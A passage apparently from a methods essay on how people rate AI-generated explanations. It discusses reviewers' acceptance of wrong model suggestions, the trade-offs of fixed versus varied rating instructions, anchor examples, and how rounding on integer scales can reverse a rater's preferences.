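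Three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. That result is less certain, because fewer than half the participants had answered the survey about AI, and people with different attitudes may also differ in other ways.

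Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Checking an explanation's score is probably more like applying those rules than spotting a wrong digit. If a form asks for a written justification only when a reviewer changes the model's score, reviewers will probably leave more bad scores in place. Asking for a justification whether they keep or change the score would make the effort of the two choices more equal. Agreement between reviewers is also a poor check because, as Beck and colleagues point out, it can be high simply because everyone saw the same suggestion.

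### The case for one fixed instruction

Using several instructions makes it harder to compare studies. A laboratory that wants to know whether this year's explanations are better than last year's should use the same instruction both times. Otherwise, a half-point gain might come from a more generous rubric. But even a fixed instruction can favour one year's explanations. If last year's were highlights and this year's are written reasons, an instruction that rewards complete sentences would give this year's explanations an advantage.

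A fixed instruction is also right for a prescriptive study, such as when a company wants to know which explanations best meet its published rubric. The interaction between method and instruction is then no longer a source of error, and the error variance with 500 ratings is 0.002. But the result doesn't show what people find convincing.

Shared reference points can make raters' scores more comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that one rater may use only the bottom tenth of a 100-point scale and another only the top tenth. Averaging their scores makes sense only if both agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same scores. Researchers can arrange this by showing every rater the same two extreme examples. This works for tasks with a narrow range of good answers, such as translation, but not for stories, which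 can be good in many ways. Explanations probably fall in between.

A bad rating scale can distort a study's result even when the instruction is good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging whole-number ratings can reverse a rater's real preference. Suppose a rater values every written reason at 2.9 out of 5, half the highlights at 2.1 and the other half at 3.1. The rater prefers written reasons on average, by 2.9 to 2.6. But if the rater rounds each value up to a whole number, written reasons average 3 and highlights average 3.5. A continuous scale avoids this.

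A single standard also makes less sense if raters hold different but stable views, because the average rating may match nobody's opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a way to separate variation that comes from the items, the raters and the labelling situation, and to test whether raters behave as if one right answer exists.

The fact-checking study could get most of both benefits by giving half its raters an instruction that other studies already use and dividing the rest among three alternatives. The first half's ratings could be compared with earlier work, and the other half's would show whether the ranking depends on that instruction.
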